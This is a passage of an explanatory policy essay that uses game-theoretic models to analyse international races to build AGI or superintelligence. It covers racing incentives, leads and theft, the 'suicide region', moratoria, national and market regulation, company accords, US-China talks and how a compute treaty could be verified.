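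If both countries choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance is $x$, less than 50%. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm $c$, which stands for dangers such as loss of control, new weapons in the wrong hands or a war between great powers.

Suppose the other country is cautious. Accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to $1-x$, and being first is worth $A-B$ more than being second. Accelerating is therefore worthwhile if

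$$(0.5-x)(A-B) > c .$$

With $A=100$, $B=40$ and $x=0.3$, the left side is $0.2 \times 60 = 12$. A country's expected payoffs are then:

| | Rival cautious, $c=10$ | Rival accelerates, $c=10$ | Rival cautious, $c=20$ | Rival accelerates, $c=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 48 | 70 | 38 |
| Accelerates | 72 | 60 | 62 | 50 |

When $c=10$, accelerating is better whatever the rival does, so both countries accelerate and get 60 when they could have had 70 by both being cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When $c=20$, a country facing a cautious rival does better by being cautious too, so mutual caution is stable. Mutual acceleration is also stable, because neither country wants to be the only cautious one. This is a coordination game, and the outcome depends on what each country expects the other to do.

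If its rival is accelerating, a country always gains 12 by accelerating too, even if $c$ is 1,000, because it suffers the loss $c$ whatever it does. But the size of the catastrophe does affect the choice of a country that is unsure what its rival will do. With these numbers, caution has the higher expected payoff if the chance that the rival will also be cautious is above $12/c$. A worse catastrophe therefore reduces how much trust the country needs, from 60% when $c=20$ to 12% when $c=100$.

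The result depends heavily on the assumption that both countries incur $c$ even if the cautious one wins. That seems reasonable if the danger is war or a leak of dangerous technology from the accelerating country's project, but less so if the danger is that the first AGI escapes control, because then only the winner's precautions matter. If the countries incurred $c$ only when an accelerating country won, caution would be the better response even to an accelerating rival once $c$ was above 40. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that the result could also change if a second accelerating country added to the risk, or if the countries had different information or different views of the danger.

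In another version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, so each can threaten to accelerate permanently if the other ever does. This can preserve caution even in the prisoner's dilemma, because a country that accelerates first has a head start only until its rival responds. With $c=10$ and no income before AGI, the threat works unless the chance of AGI arriving within the round is above 83%. With $c=1$, that chance must be below about 8%. A round is in effect the time it takes to notice cheating and react, so early detection matters most when the shared danger looks small.

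Income from ordinary AI products can make a country less cautious. Suppose $c=20$ and each round has a 10% chance of producing AGI. A country that chooses one pace for the whole race would then accelerate if doing so earned it 0.9 more per round than caution would, which is less than 1% of the value of being first.

Root's model in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), also published by RAND, has a bleaker result. The United States and China would have the highest economic growth if they cooperated, but in equilibrium they sabotage each other. "Wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs and the possibility of preemptive strikes make this worse. So does repeating the game, although repetition can help in Abraham and colleagues' model. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. It is therefore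 risky to assume that the two countries will learn restraint over a long rivalry.

### From two countries to many

Abraham and colleagues leave games with more than two players to future work. The extension below is only an illustration, and RAND is not responsible for its numbers.

Suppose there are $n$ countries. One of them gets 100 for being first and each of the others gets 40. A country's chance of being first is proportional to its weight, which is 1 if it is cautious and 7/3 if it accelerates. With two countries, this gives the same 70% and 30% as before. If everyone else is cautious, a country that accelerates gains

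$$60\left(\frac{7/3}{7/3+n-1}-\frac1n\right)$$

before paying $c$. For a shared cost of 20, the results are:

| Number of countries | Gain from accelerating alone, before $c$ | Chance that restraint survives if each country has a 10% chance of misjudging the risk | Trust needed in each other country |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 0.81 | 60% |
| 5 | 10 | 0.59 | 82% |
| 10 | 6 | 0.35 | 87% |

Each country is less tempted to accelerate when there are five or ten countries than when there are two, because it has more competitors to beat. (The temptation is very slightly larger with three than with two.) Dispersion helps in this respect, but a single country that accelerates puts all the others at risk, and they then gain by accelerating too. Restraint therefore lasts only if every country keeps to it. If each country has an independent 10% chance of underestimating the risk so badly that it accelerates,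 the probability that none of $n$ countries does is $0.9^n$.

The last column shows the minimum probability of restraint that a country must expect from each of the others for its own caution to be worthwhile, assuming they choose independently. This minimum rises from 60% to 87% even though the temptation halves.

These figures probably overstate the harm from extra countries. In a group of ten, a country has to make a larger mistake before it accelerates, because it must believe the cost is below 6, rather than below 12 as in a group of two. Such mistakes should be rarer, although each country's chance of making one would have to fall from 10% to about 2% for ten countries to be as reliable as two. Mistakes may also be correlated, because if all ten governments rely on the same scientific assessment, they may all be right or all be wrong. And the only countries that count here are those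 that could plausibly reach AGI first, or cause a catastrophe by trying, and there are currently far fewer of these than countries with AI projects.

### How a lead affects racing

The countries in RAND's model are identical, so neither has a lead it could use for safety work. In practice, a country that is twelve months ahead could use six of those months for safety and still finish first. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which describes itself as a rough research note, concludes that a larger American lead over China would give the United States less incentive to race. Speeding up American development now could therefore reduce racing later. Similarly, in Armstrong and colleagues' model, when capabilities are public, the leader takes more precautions as its lead grows.

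A lead helps only if the leader uses it to slow down, and that may be politically hard. A government that has justified years of spending as necessary to beat China would have trouble explaining a pause when it was close to winning.

The country behind may also respond to a large gap differently from the leader. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can each pause, which carries no risk of catastrophe, or race, which carries a 15% risk. Pausing also slows a state down. When the states are nearly level, both race unless they put great weight on avoiding catastrophe. When one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races, since the pause gives the state behind a chance to overtake.

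Both states pause if a catastrophe would be harmful enough, and Roussel and colleagues argue that governments and the public are coming to see it as more harmful. Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on developing superintelligence.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points in the same direction about laggards. If its players could only be always safe or always unsafe, theory predicts that both would be unsafe when the risk of disaster is below about 52%, that both would be safe when it is above about 92%, and that either outcome could last in between. A high enough risk guarantees safety in this game because the unsafe player bears the disaster, but it never does in RAND's, where the cautious country suffers too.

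A very large lead is also dangerous because a country that thinks its rival is about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, and sees no hope of catching up, may choose to attack the rival's data centres. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state could race without a serious risk of such a conflict only if its adversaries did not understand what was at stake, did not know about the project, or believed they could win. Adversaries would believe they could win only if the race were close, which is when cutting corners on safety is most tempting. So a lead large enough to reduce that temptation may increase the risk of conflict.

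According to IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a small lead could also grow rapidly once one side automates AI research, because better AI would then build even better AI faster. Two projects only months apart might soon differ greatly in capability, which gives both a reason to hurry before that happens.

#### Theft and the effective lead

A lead protects a country only if its rival can't copy the leading model. Suppose the United States is nine months ahead and Chinese spies copy its best model on the day it is finished. The US lead shrinks to the time China needs to get the model running and build on it. Brundage, writing in the same collection as Kreps, thinks other states would then be limited mainly by the computing power they had for adapting and running the stolen system. Distillation, which IFP blames for part of China's catching up, also shortens a lead, but by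 less.

In 2025, AI companies were not close to being secure against well-resourced states. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite a five-level security scale on which a company at the highest level can resist such states' top-priority operations. They put leading companies at level 2 or 3, and doubt that any fix could raise them to 4 or 5 within a few months. Spending on security could therefore do more for a country's effective lead than spending the same amount on speed.

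Theft can make racing worse, but it also makes coming second less bad, which reduces the reward for coming first. If the chance to steal the model raised $B$ from 40 to 70 in RAND's game, the threshold would fall from 12 to 6, and at $c=10$ the prisoner's dilemma would become a coordination game. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how fast the winner could turn its AGI into military power. If that takes years, a thief has time to catch up, but if it takes weeks, the loser gets little from a stolen copy and the leader gets little from its shortened lead.

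#### Merging projects to gain a lead

American projects have most of the world's computing power, and Forethought accepts that pooling it would speed up a merged project. But it expects several other effects of a merger to work against a longer American lead. China might respond by merging its own projects, possibly faster and more efficiently than the United States. It would have a stronger motive to steal from the single American project, and perhaps to obstruct it, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project might also be more bureaucratic and less innovative than several competing ones.

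Forethought is unsure of the total effect, but guesses that racing between the two countries would intensify. A merger would end the race between American companies, so whether it reduced racing overall would depend on which race was doing more damage to safety.

### The "suicide region"

In RAND's model, countries choose their pace before a race starts. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models the end of a race, when two countries can each deploy AGI and must decide whether to go first.

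The AGI is worth $V$. It is safe with probability $\pi$, which grows as countries spend longer on safety research. The country that deploys first (the leader) pays an investment cost $I$ and, if the AGI is safe, keeps a share $1-S$ of its value, while the follower gets the share $S$. If the AGI is unsafe, each country loses $D$. The expected payoffs are

$$L = (1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I, \qquad F = S\pi V-(1-\pi)D .$$

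A country prefers leading to following when $L > F$. The expected loss from catastrophe, $(1-\pi)D$, is in both payoffs and cancels, which leaves

$$V > \frac{I}{(1-2S)\pi} .$$

For deployment to be worth more than nothing to the leader, $L$ has to be above zero, which requires

$$V > \frac{I+(1-\pi)D}{(1-S)\pi} .$$

When $V$ is between these two thresholds, a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first. Tan calls this range the "suicide region".

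Suppose $I=10$, $D=100$, $\pi=0.8$ and the winner takes everything, so $S=0$. The thresholds are 12.5 and 37.5. If $V=30$, the leader expects $-6$ and the follower $-20$, so each country wants to lead. If the catastrophe is ten times as bad, the payoffs become $-186$ and $-200$. Leading is still better by 14, so neither country is deterred, but the upper threshold rises to 262.5, which enlarges the region between the thresholds.

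The same cancellation occurs in RAND's game, where a country facing an accelerating rival gains 12 whatever the value of $c$. But a country in RAND's game can hope that its rival will hold back, whereas the follower in Tan's model always faces a rival that deploys immediately.

The suicide region describes countries that already assume the other won't hold back, and changing that assumption changes the answer. If neither country deployed, each would get 0, which is better than $-6$. If the rival would wait until its AGI was 95% safe, following would be worth $-5$, which is also slightly better than leading now. With the larger catastrophe, following would be worth $-50$ and leading now $-186$. So the size of the catastrophe does matter if waiting makes the eventual AGI safer, as it does in Tan's own account of safety research.

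Tan also considers a country that believes its own AGI is safer than its rival's. This belief increases the country's advantage from going first by $D(\pi_{\text{self}}-\pi_{\text{rival}})$. If it thinks its own AGI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 60% chance, this adds 20 to the advantage in the first example, enough to justify deploying an AGI with no economic value. The more such a country fears a catastrophe, the more eager it is to deploy. If each country believes its own AGI is safer, at least one of them is wrong, but both will hurry to deploy.

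One remedy is to share the prize. In the example, if the winner must give 40% of the value to the other country, both thresholds are 62.5 and the suicide region disappears. Another is to make the deploying country liable for the damage, so that the loss no longer cancels out. Tan accepts that nobody could collect after an existential catastrophe, but argues that the liability could still deter deployment beforehand.

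Tan derives these thresholds for two players. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) restates the setting for any number of players and notes that partners are easier to find and violations easier to see in a small group, although each deal still takes effort to make and check. The loss from catastrophe would also cancel in a larger group, but sharing the prize would become harder. In the example, if there were five countries and the four followers divided their share equally, the winner would have to give up about 73% of the value to close the region.

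More countries would also make Tan's pessimistic assumption more realistic. If each rival independently has a 30% chance of deploying now, the chance that at least one of them does is 30% with one rival, 76% with four and 96% with nine. A country's own restraint therefore achieves less as the number of rivals grows.

Tan and an article published by the Lowy Institute both place the current race between the United States and China inside the suicide region. Nobody knows $V$, $\pi$ or $D$ well enough to calculate whether it belongs there, so the claim is best read as a judgement about what the two governments fear.

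### Is racing rational?

The American government's stated policy is to win the AI race. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has "Winning the Race" in the title and, as quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win. In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission advised Congress to fund a programme to acquire AGI, like the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bombs.

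Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct the reasoning behind racing as four claims: AGI is feasible soon, whoever controls it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a hostile state with that advantage would be a grave threat, and some other country is racing or soon will be. People who hold this view can accept that AGI is dangerous and still favour racing. They may expect safety research to need the most advanced models, both to study and to use as researchers, so that slowing down would delay safety as well. They may also think a democracy would do less harm with such power than an authoritarian state.

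Katzke and Futerman assume that superintelligence would give a decisive advantage, and argue that this would make racing self-defeating. A superintelligence able to overcome a nuclear power's defences would give that power a reason to attack the project before it was finished. It could also defeat its own makers if they lost control of it, and control would be hardest during the very fast improvement needed to gain such an advantage. Even a controlled superintelligence could let a few people dominate the country that built it.

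They conclude that states face a *trust dilemma*, which has the same structure as RAND's coordination game. In their example, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too, so monitoring wouldn't have to be close to perfect.

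The argument depends heavily on valuing racing alone at only 2. A government that expected to win, keep control and avoid a war might value it at 15, and would then race whatever its rival did. Katzke and Futerman have good reasons to think such a government would be overconfident, but their dilemma exists only if governments agree with them. A proponent of racing could also reply that a rival that doesn't share Katzke and Futerman's fears would take advantage of restraint.

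Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which each side's payoff is 3 for mutual restraint, 4 for racing alone, 2 for mutual racing, and 0 for holding back alone. They lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1 because of its risks, which include accidents, misuse and preventive war. They then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, because a country that is first might still need to be many steps ahead to dominate its rival, and theft or sabotage could prevent such a lead.

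With the new numbers, racing is now better than restraint only if the rival races. In that case racing gives 1 and restraint gives 0, while both give 3 if the rival holds back. The payoffs alone therefore don't establish that restraint is in a country's interest. The argument also needs a country's own racing to make its rival more likely to race, and cooperation or deterrence to be able to make the rival less likely to race. If that is true, the country is partly choosing between an outcome where both hold back, which gives it 3, and one where both race, which gives it 1, so restraint looks much better.

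They wrote in July 2025 that the world was not in a race to AGI. Their evidence that a race was avoidable included low government investment in frontier AI, the movement of talent between leading companies and countries, and the many open-weight frontier models. Private spending has since grown so large that low government investment is weak evidence of restraint, although Chinese developers still publish their weights.

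The value of winning is disputed too. James Fearon, in the same collection as Kreps, doubts that AGI would free any state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. A country planning to destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once couldn't test its plan, and the rival could use decoys, move its weapons around or find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power that lost the race would have less wealth and influence but would probably survive, so the reward for taking catastrophic risks would be much smaller. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail may still attack.

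Kreps argues for speed for a different reason. She worries less about who is ahead than about how long countries remain uncertain about each other's progress. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty contributed to crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. In her view, faster development, with published test results and visible use of computing power, could shorten the dangerous period. AGI might also help governments predict how a rival would react in a crisis.

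Brundage replies that the speed itself is the danger. He reports that outside testing of new models now lasts days or weeks, while two years earlier companies sometimes held a model back for many months. He attributes the change partly to better testing methods and partly to competition. He notes that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind all let them relax safeguards if others do.

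Kreps assumes that governments can see enough of each other's progress to update their expectations, but competition gives them reasons to hide it. She acknowledges that an open state may be at a disadvantage against a secretive rival. Her argument for faster development depends on openness, so it offers little support for a secret race to stay ahead.

Some researchers recommend preparing for a race without trying to win it. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (Mazarr) proposes mutual restraint, assurances and greater resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States strengthen its AI systems against disruption and develop defences against an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whether or not anyone slows down. Such defences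 might raise $B$, RAND's term for the value of coming second. A country that can survive coming second has less reason to risk a catastrophe to come first.

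## Regulating a race that crosses borders

A single government can bind every project in its territory with one rule. When the four companies in the opening example are in four different countries, all four governments have to adopt the rule, and each must decide without knowing whether the others will. The first government to adopt it slows down only the company in its own country.

A safety rule reduces risk much more when countries adopt it together. Suppose again that each of the four projects has an independent 5% risk of causing a catastrophe, making the overall risk 18.5%, and that the rule would cut a project's risk to 1%. The overall risk falls to about 15% if one country adopts the rule, and to about 4% if all four do.

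### National rules

A national rule needs the consent of only one government, and that government has powers no international body has. Its inspectors can enter a company's offices and read its records, and its courts can fine the company or shut it down. But the rule applies only inside that country, so it covers less of frontier AI development as projects spread to more countries.

Fear of foreign competition can also stop a government from making the rule at all. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the AI race. In February 2025, US Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. That May, the US House of Representatives passed a bill containing a ten-year ban on state-level AI regulation. Supporters of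 the ban warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, but the ban didn't become law. If every government reasons like this, they all end up with weaker rules and none gains an advantage.

Abiri accepts that AI raises real security problems but argues that deregulation fails to solve them. One of his reasons is that leads don't last, and he cites a performance gap between American and Chinese systems that shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Such percentages are a poor guide to the size of a lead, though, and IFP's estimate of 6.5 months suggests that America still has a short but real one.

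Abiri also argues that clear rules often help innovation, because companies know what the law expects of them. He notes that much of the supporting research is about environmental regulation. Findings about car exhaust rules may not apply to a rule that holds back a frontier model for two months of testing. If he is right, though, a country needs a treaty much less. In RAND's two-country game, a cautious country facing an accelerating rival has a 30% chance of being first, so accelerating against a cautious rival gains 12 before subtracting the shared harm. If good rules slowed the cautious country so little that its chance were 45%, accelerating would gain only 3, and a country facing a cautious rival would hold back without a treaty whenever the shared harm was above 3.

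American policy in 2026 suggests that the government does not believe this. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *The case for United Nations leadership on AI* (2026), an opinion article in the Mail & Guardian, notes that the order rejected "overly burdensome regulation". It attributes the deadlock partly to Washington's fear that binding limits would weaken American firms while China advanced under a different system, and partly to Beijing's resistance to rules written elsewhere.

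### Rules attached to a market

A government can also regulate foreign companies that want to sell to its people. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies to any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if it took more than $10^{25}$ operations to train. The developer of such a model must test it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate the model itself and order it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

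No foreign government has to agree to any of this, which is a major advantage for a region with hardly any frontier projects of its own. The rule can also reach ten foreign developers in ten countries as easily as ten in one, as long as they all want European customers.

The Act is much weaker against a race to superintelligence. Its duties apply to models on the market, and it excludes models that a company uses only for research and development before release. It also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A company could therefore use its best model privately to build the next one, and a government laboratory might never put one on the market. The Commission can order a developer to withdraw an open-weight model, but it can't recall copies people have already downloaded.

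Market access also gives regulators only limited leverage. A company that depends on ordinary sales will usually accept some testing to keep its European customers, but one that believes it is months from superintelligence may prefer to lose them. Customer boycotts had no effect in the early regime of Han and colleagues' model for the same reason. The company's own government may also take its side. Abiri describes American pressure on allies to adopt the same deregulatory approach, which makes it harder for Europe to enforce its rules against American firms.

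### Promises between companies

Companies could slow down together without waiting for governments. They would have to agree on what to limit and let outsiders check that they comply. If one company broke the agreement, the main punishment would be that the others stopped keeping it too. Each additional company makes this harder, especially if it answers to a government that wants it to win. An agreement between competitors to hold back their products may also break competition law.

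Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed a version of this in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September 2026. According to the news agency ANI, he set out three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk posted that "Dario is right".

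The companies committed to working with evaluators, which each can do by itself, though it might slow them slightly. A limit on pace would require them to trust their rivals, because a company that keeps to it loses ground to any company that doesn't. The industry was also divided about whether to slow down at all. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* lists Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta among those who wanted development to continue at speed. Nvidia has a stake in this because it sells chips to the companies that build frontier models.

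On 29 September six American companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. (The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not superintelligence in the sense used here.) Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes four layers of checks. Companies monitor their models during training and deployment, an internal team tests the monitoring, an outside auditor tests it again, and independent board members review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems.

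CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports the timetable that followed on 3 December. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. Their board committees are to aim to meet by the same date.

The accord could make each company more careful, particularly if the auditors are competent and the boards listen to them. But it doesn't limit how fast anyone develops AI, and it has no formal enforcement mechanism. President Trump called it "morally binding". A company that broke its promises might still face legal action under existing law, since the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned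 companies against using safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out, so he may be suspicious of a joint slowdown.

All six signatories are American, so Congress could turn the accord into law without consulting another country. Such a law would remove the disadvantage a careful company has against careless American competitors, but not against Chinese ones. The administration has also repeatedly rejected sweeping federal legislation.

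### A treaty between the leading powers

About 82% of the AI compute added between 2022 and mid-2026 ended up in the United States or China, according to Epoch AI's figures. A treaty between those two countries could therefore cover most of the frontier. Each would still need some assurance that the other was complying.

RAND's game can show how much assurance. Accelerating against a cautious rival gains a country 12, and if the shared harm is 5, a net temptation of 7 remains. Suppose a treaty makes a country lose a further 20 if the other side catches it accelerating, perhaps through sanctions or the loss of chip supplies. If $p$ is the chance of being caught, restraint pays when

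$$20p > 7, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p > 0.35 .$$

Inspections can deter cheating without being nearly certain to detect it, but only if the penalty is serious. If the penalty were 10, the chance of detection would have to be above 70%, and if it were below 7, even perfect detection would not be enough.

The 35% threshold applies to a country that expects its rival to keep the treaty. If the rival is already accelerating, both countries suffer the shared harm anyway and a country gains the full 12 by cheating, so the chance of detection has to exceed 60%. Between 35% and 60%, either mutual restraint or mutual cheating can last. A treaty with moderately good inspection could therefore work for years and then collapse after one well-founded accusation.

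Inspectors also have to detect a secret project before it is finished. If the project takes a year, inspectors who have a 3.5% chance of noticing it each month will catch it about 35% of the time. If it takes three months, they need a monthly chance of about 13% to be as likely to catch it. A country that expects its secret project to bring a decisive strategic advantage will ignore any penalty due after the project is finished, because it expects that nobody could impose the penalty by then.

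Adding countries has two opposite effects. The table uses the same illustrative extension of RAND's game as before, with a shared harm of 5 and a penalty of 20.

| Number of countries | Detection needed if all the others hold back | Detection needed if one other country is accelerating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35% | 60% |
| 5 | 26% | 44% |
| 10 | 7% | 29% |

A country is less tempted to be the only cheat in a group of ten than in a pair, so inspectors don't need to catch it as often. But when one of the ten accelerates, the detection rate needed to restrain each of the others roughly quadruples. A larger treaty is therefore more sensitive to a single holdout and more likely to have one. The table also assumes that somebody imposes the penalty, but each of ten members may prefer to let the other nine bear the cost of sanctions.

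#### The US-China dialogue

The United States and China have not begun negotiating such a treaty. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*).

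In a speech quoted by the Russian state agency Sputnik in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the US and China were setting up a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. He said they also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He added that the two countries' interests would not always align, according to UA.News' *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

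Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua gave a more general account, in which Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. The military agreement does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

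None of this involves inspection or a penalty, so it leaves the calculation above unchanged. It could still affect what each government believes about the other, which would matter in the coordination version of RAND's game but not in the prisoner's dilemma. In the coordination version, exchanging test methods and incident reports might help by showing each government what the other is worried about.

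A warning channel also has a more immediate use. If an AI system developed in one country broke into computers in the other, a prompt explanation could keep the victim from treating an accident as an attack.

The United States and China are still competing openly while they hold this dialogue. Bessent said the United States would continue to restrict sales of advanced chips to China, although it has licensed some, including Nvidia's H200. During the same visit, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, so a binding treaty looks unlikely under his administration.

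### What inspectors can count

Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. *Verification* is how parties to an agreement check that the others comply. It is easiest for the physical parts of AI development.

An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second at peak. If a developer achieves 40% of this over a 90-day training run, each chip performs about $3 \times 10^{21}$ operations, so a run of $10^{26}$ operations needs around 32,000 chips. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 45 megawatts. That much power is difficult to hide from an electricity company, and satellites can photograph the buildings and cooling equipment.

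Inspectors could therefore begin with the chips. Few factories make advanced chips, so a treaty could require a register that tracks each one from the factory to a data centre. Inspectors would then visit the large data centres and check the chips there against the register to find any that are missing. They would also examine records of how many chips worked together and for how long, to find any training run above the agreed limit.

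Smuggling would be a serious problem for the register. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents have been smuggled into China, enough for about 20 simultaneous runs of $10^{26}$ operations if one operator could bring them together. They are probably scattered among many owners, which makes a single huge run harder, but a treaty that began by counting new chips would miss all of them.

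How the chips are used is harder to see, because a data centre that serves chatbot users can contain the same equipment as one that trains a new model. Inspectors could look at the pattern of traffic between chips or at the software, but inspecting the software would expose trade secrets and perhaps the model itself. Inspectors could also count every chip in a data centre correctly without learning that a foreign developer was renting them.

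Some important progress needs little hardware. A researcher can find a better training method with a small experiment, and a developer can improve a finished model by training it on a rival model's answers. Better methods also make a fixed limit on computing power less effective. If they cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a model that once needed 32,000 chips would need about 3,600 two years later. Inspectors would then have to watch many more buildings, or the parties would have to keep lowering the limit.

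Safety is harder still to verify. Inspectors can confirm that a company ran a test, but they may not know whether the test would reveal a dangerous model. A treaty that bans training above a set size is therefore easier to check than one that requires adequate precautions, even though adequate precautions are closer to what the parties want.

The work of verifying a treaty grows with the number of large sites, and it grows faster if each country insists on inspecting every other country itself. Two countries would then need two sets of inspectors, five would need 20 and ten would need 90. A shared inspectorate would need only one set, but all ten countries would have to trust it with their secrets. More sites also mean more false alarms. If each site has a 1% chance per year of wrongly appearing to violate the treaty, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 18% with 20 sites and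 63% with 100. The parties would need a way to investigate an alarm before any of them responded by speeding up AI development.

However, the number of countries involved can make regulation seem harder than it is. Inspectors could cover most of the world's AI compute by dealing with the five American companies that own about 71% of it. This approach would cover a smaller share if other owners built the large data centres planned outside the United States.

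### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Some campaigners want governments to stop the race altogether. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urges governments to prohibit superintelligence now instead of waiting for another warning. More than 60 civil society organisations and experts have asked for a global moratorium on frontier AI, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The usual reply is that each state would do better by continuing AI development, whatever the others did.

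Roussel and colleagues tested that reply with the model described earlier, in which two states can each pause safely or race at a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and $1-W$ if its rival wins safely, where $W$ is the winner's advantage. If the winner loses control of its superintelligence, both states get $-C$. Racing raises a state's chance of winning as much as an extra 0.15 of capability would. The parameter $\sigma$ measures how unpredictable the contest is.

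Let $L$ be a state's chance of losing when both make the same choice, and let $B = 0.15/\sigma$. If its rival pauses, the state does better by pausing too when

$$C > \frac{W}{0.15}\left(1-e^{-B}\right)L-1 .$$

If its rival races, it does better by pausing when

$$C > \frac{0.85\,W}{0.15}\left(e^{B}-1\right)L-1 .$$

Suppose the winner takes everything ($W=1$), the contest is fairly predictable ($\sigma=0.1$) and the states are level, so $L=0.5$. The two thresholds are then 1.6 and 8.9. If governments think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, both race. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Both thresholds are low for anyone who thinks a catastrophe could mean human extinction, which is the main reason the paper's conclusion is optimistic.

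The pattern changes when one state has a lead. If it is ahead by 0.2, slightly more than racing can make up, its chance of losing is about 12% and its rival's is 88%. Both still race when $C$ is below about 1.4. Between 1.4 and 3.6, the leader pauses and its rival races. Above 3.6, both pause, and neither needs to trust the other because the leader would pause in any case. A clear lead therefore rules out a moratorium at some levels of fear where two equal states could have reached one through trust, but makes a moratorium much more secure at higher levels.

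Roussel and colleagues model only two states and expect that a moratorium would be harder with more states. Their formulas extend easily to several equal states, and the last two rows of the table below show the result.

| Equal states and assumptions | Mutual pause can last if $C$ is above | Every state pauses regardless if $C$ is above |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, $W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ | 1.6 | 8.9 |
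| Two states, smaller prize ($W=0.7$) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| Two states, less predictable contest ($\sigma=0.2$) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Five states, $W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ | 3.1 | 14.8 |
| Ten states, $W=1$, $\sigma=0.1$ | 3.7 | 16.8 |

Going from two states to five nearly doubles the level of fear needed to make a moratorium possible. With five states, each is more likely to lose a fair contest, so it has more to gain by racing. Going from five to ten makes much less difference.

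The word "moratorium" is a little misleading here, because when both states in the model pause, one of them still eventually builds a superintelligence, and it is completely safe. The model therefore describes slow, successful development. Under a permanent ban, neither state would build a superintelligence, so governments would find a ban as attractive as the modelled moratorium only if they valued the present balance of power as highly as an even chance of building a safe superintelligence themselves.

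Pausing alone is also more useful in this model than in RAND's, because only the winner's precautions matter. A state that pauses and still wins has prevented a catastrophe. Pausing alone would achieve less if a losing project could go on to build its own dangerous superintelligence, which Roussel and colleagues concede is possible.

The model also leaves out cheating. States choose only once, so a state can't announce a pause and secretly race, and the other can't detect a violation and respond. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that poor verification could make a moratorium infeasible even when both states want one.

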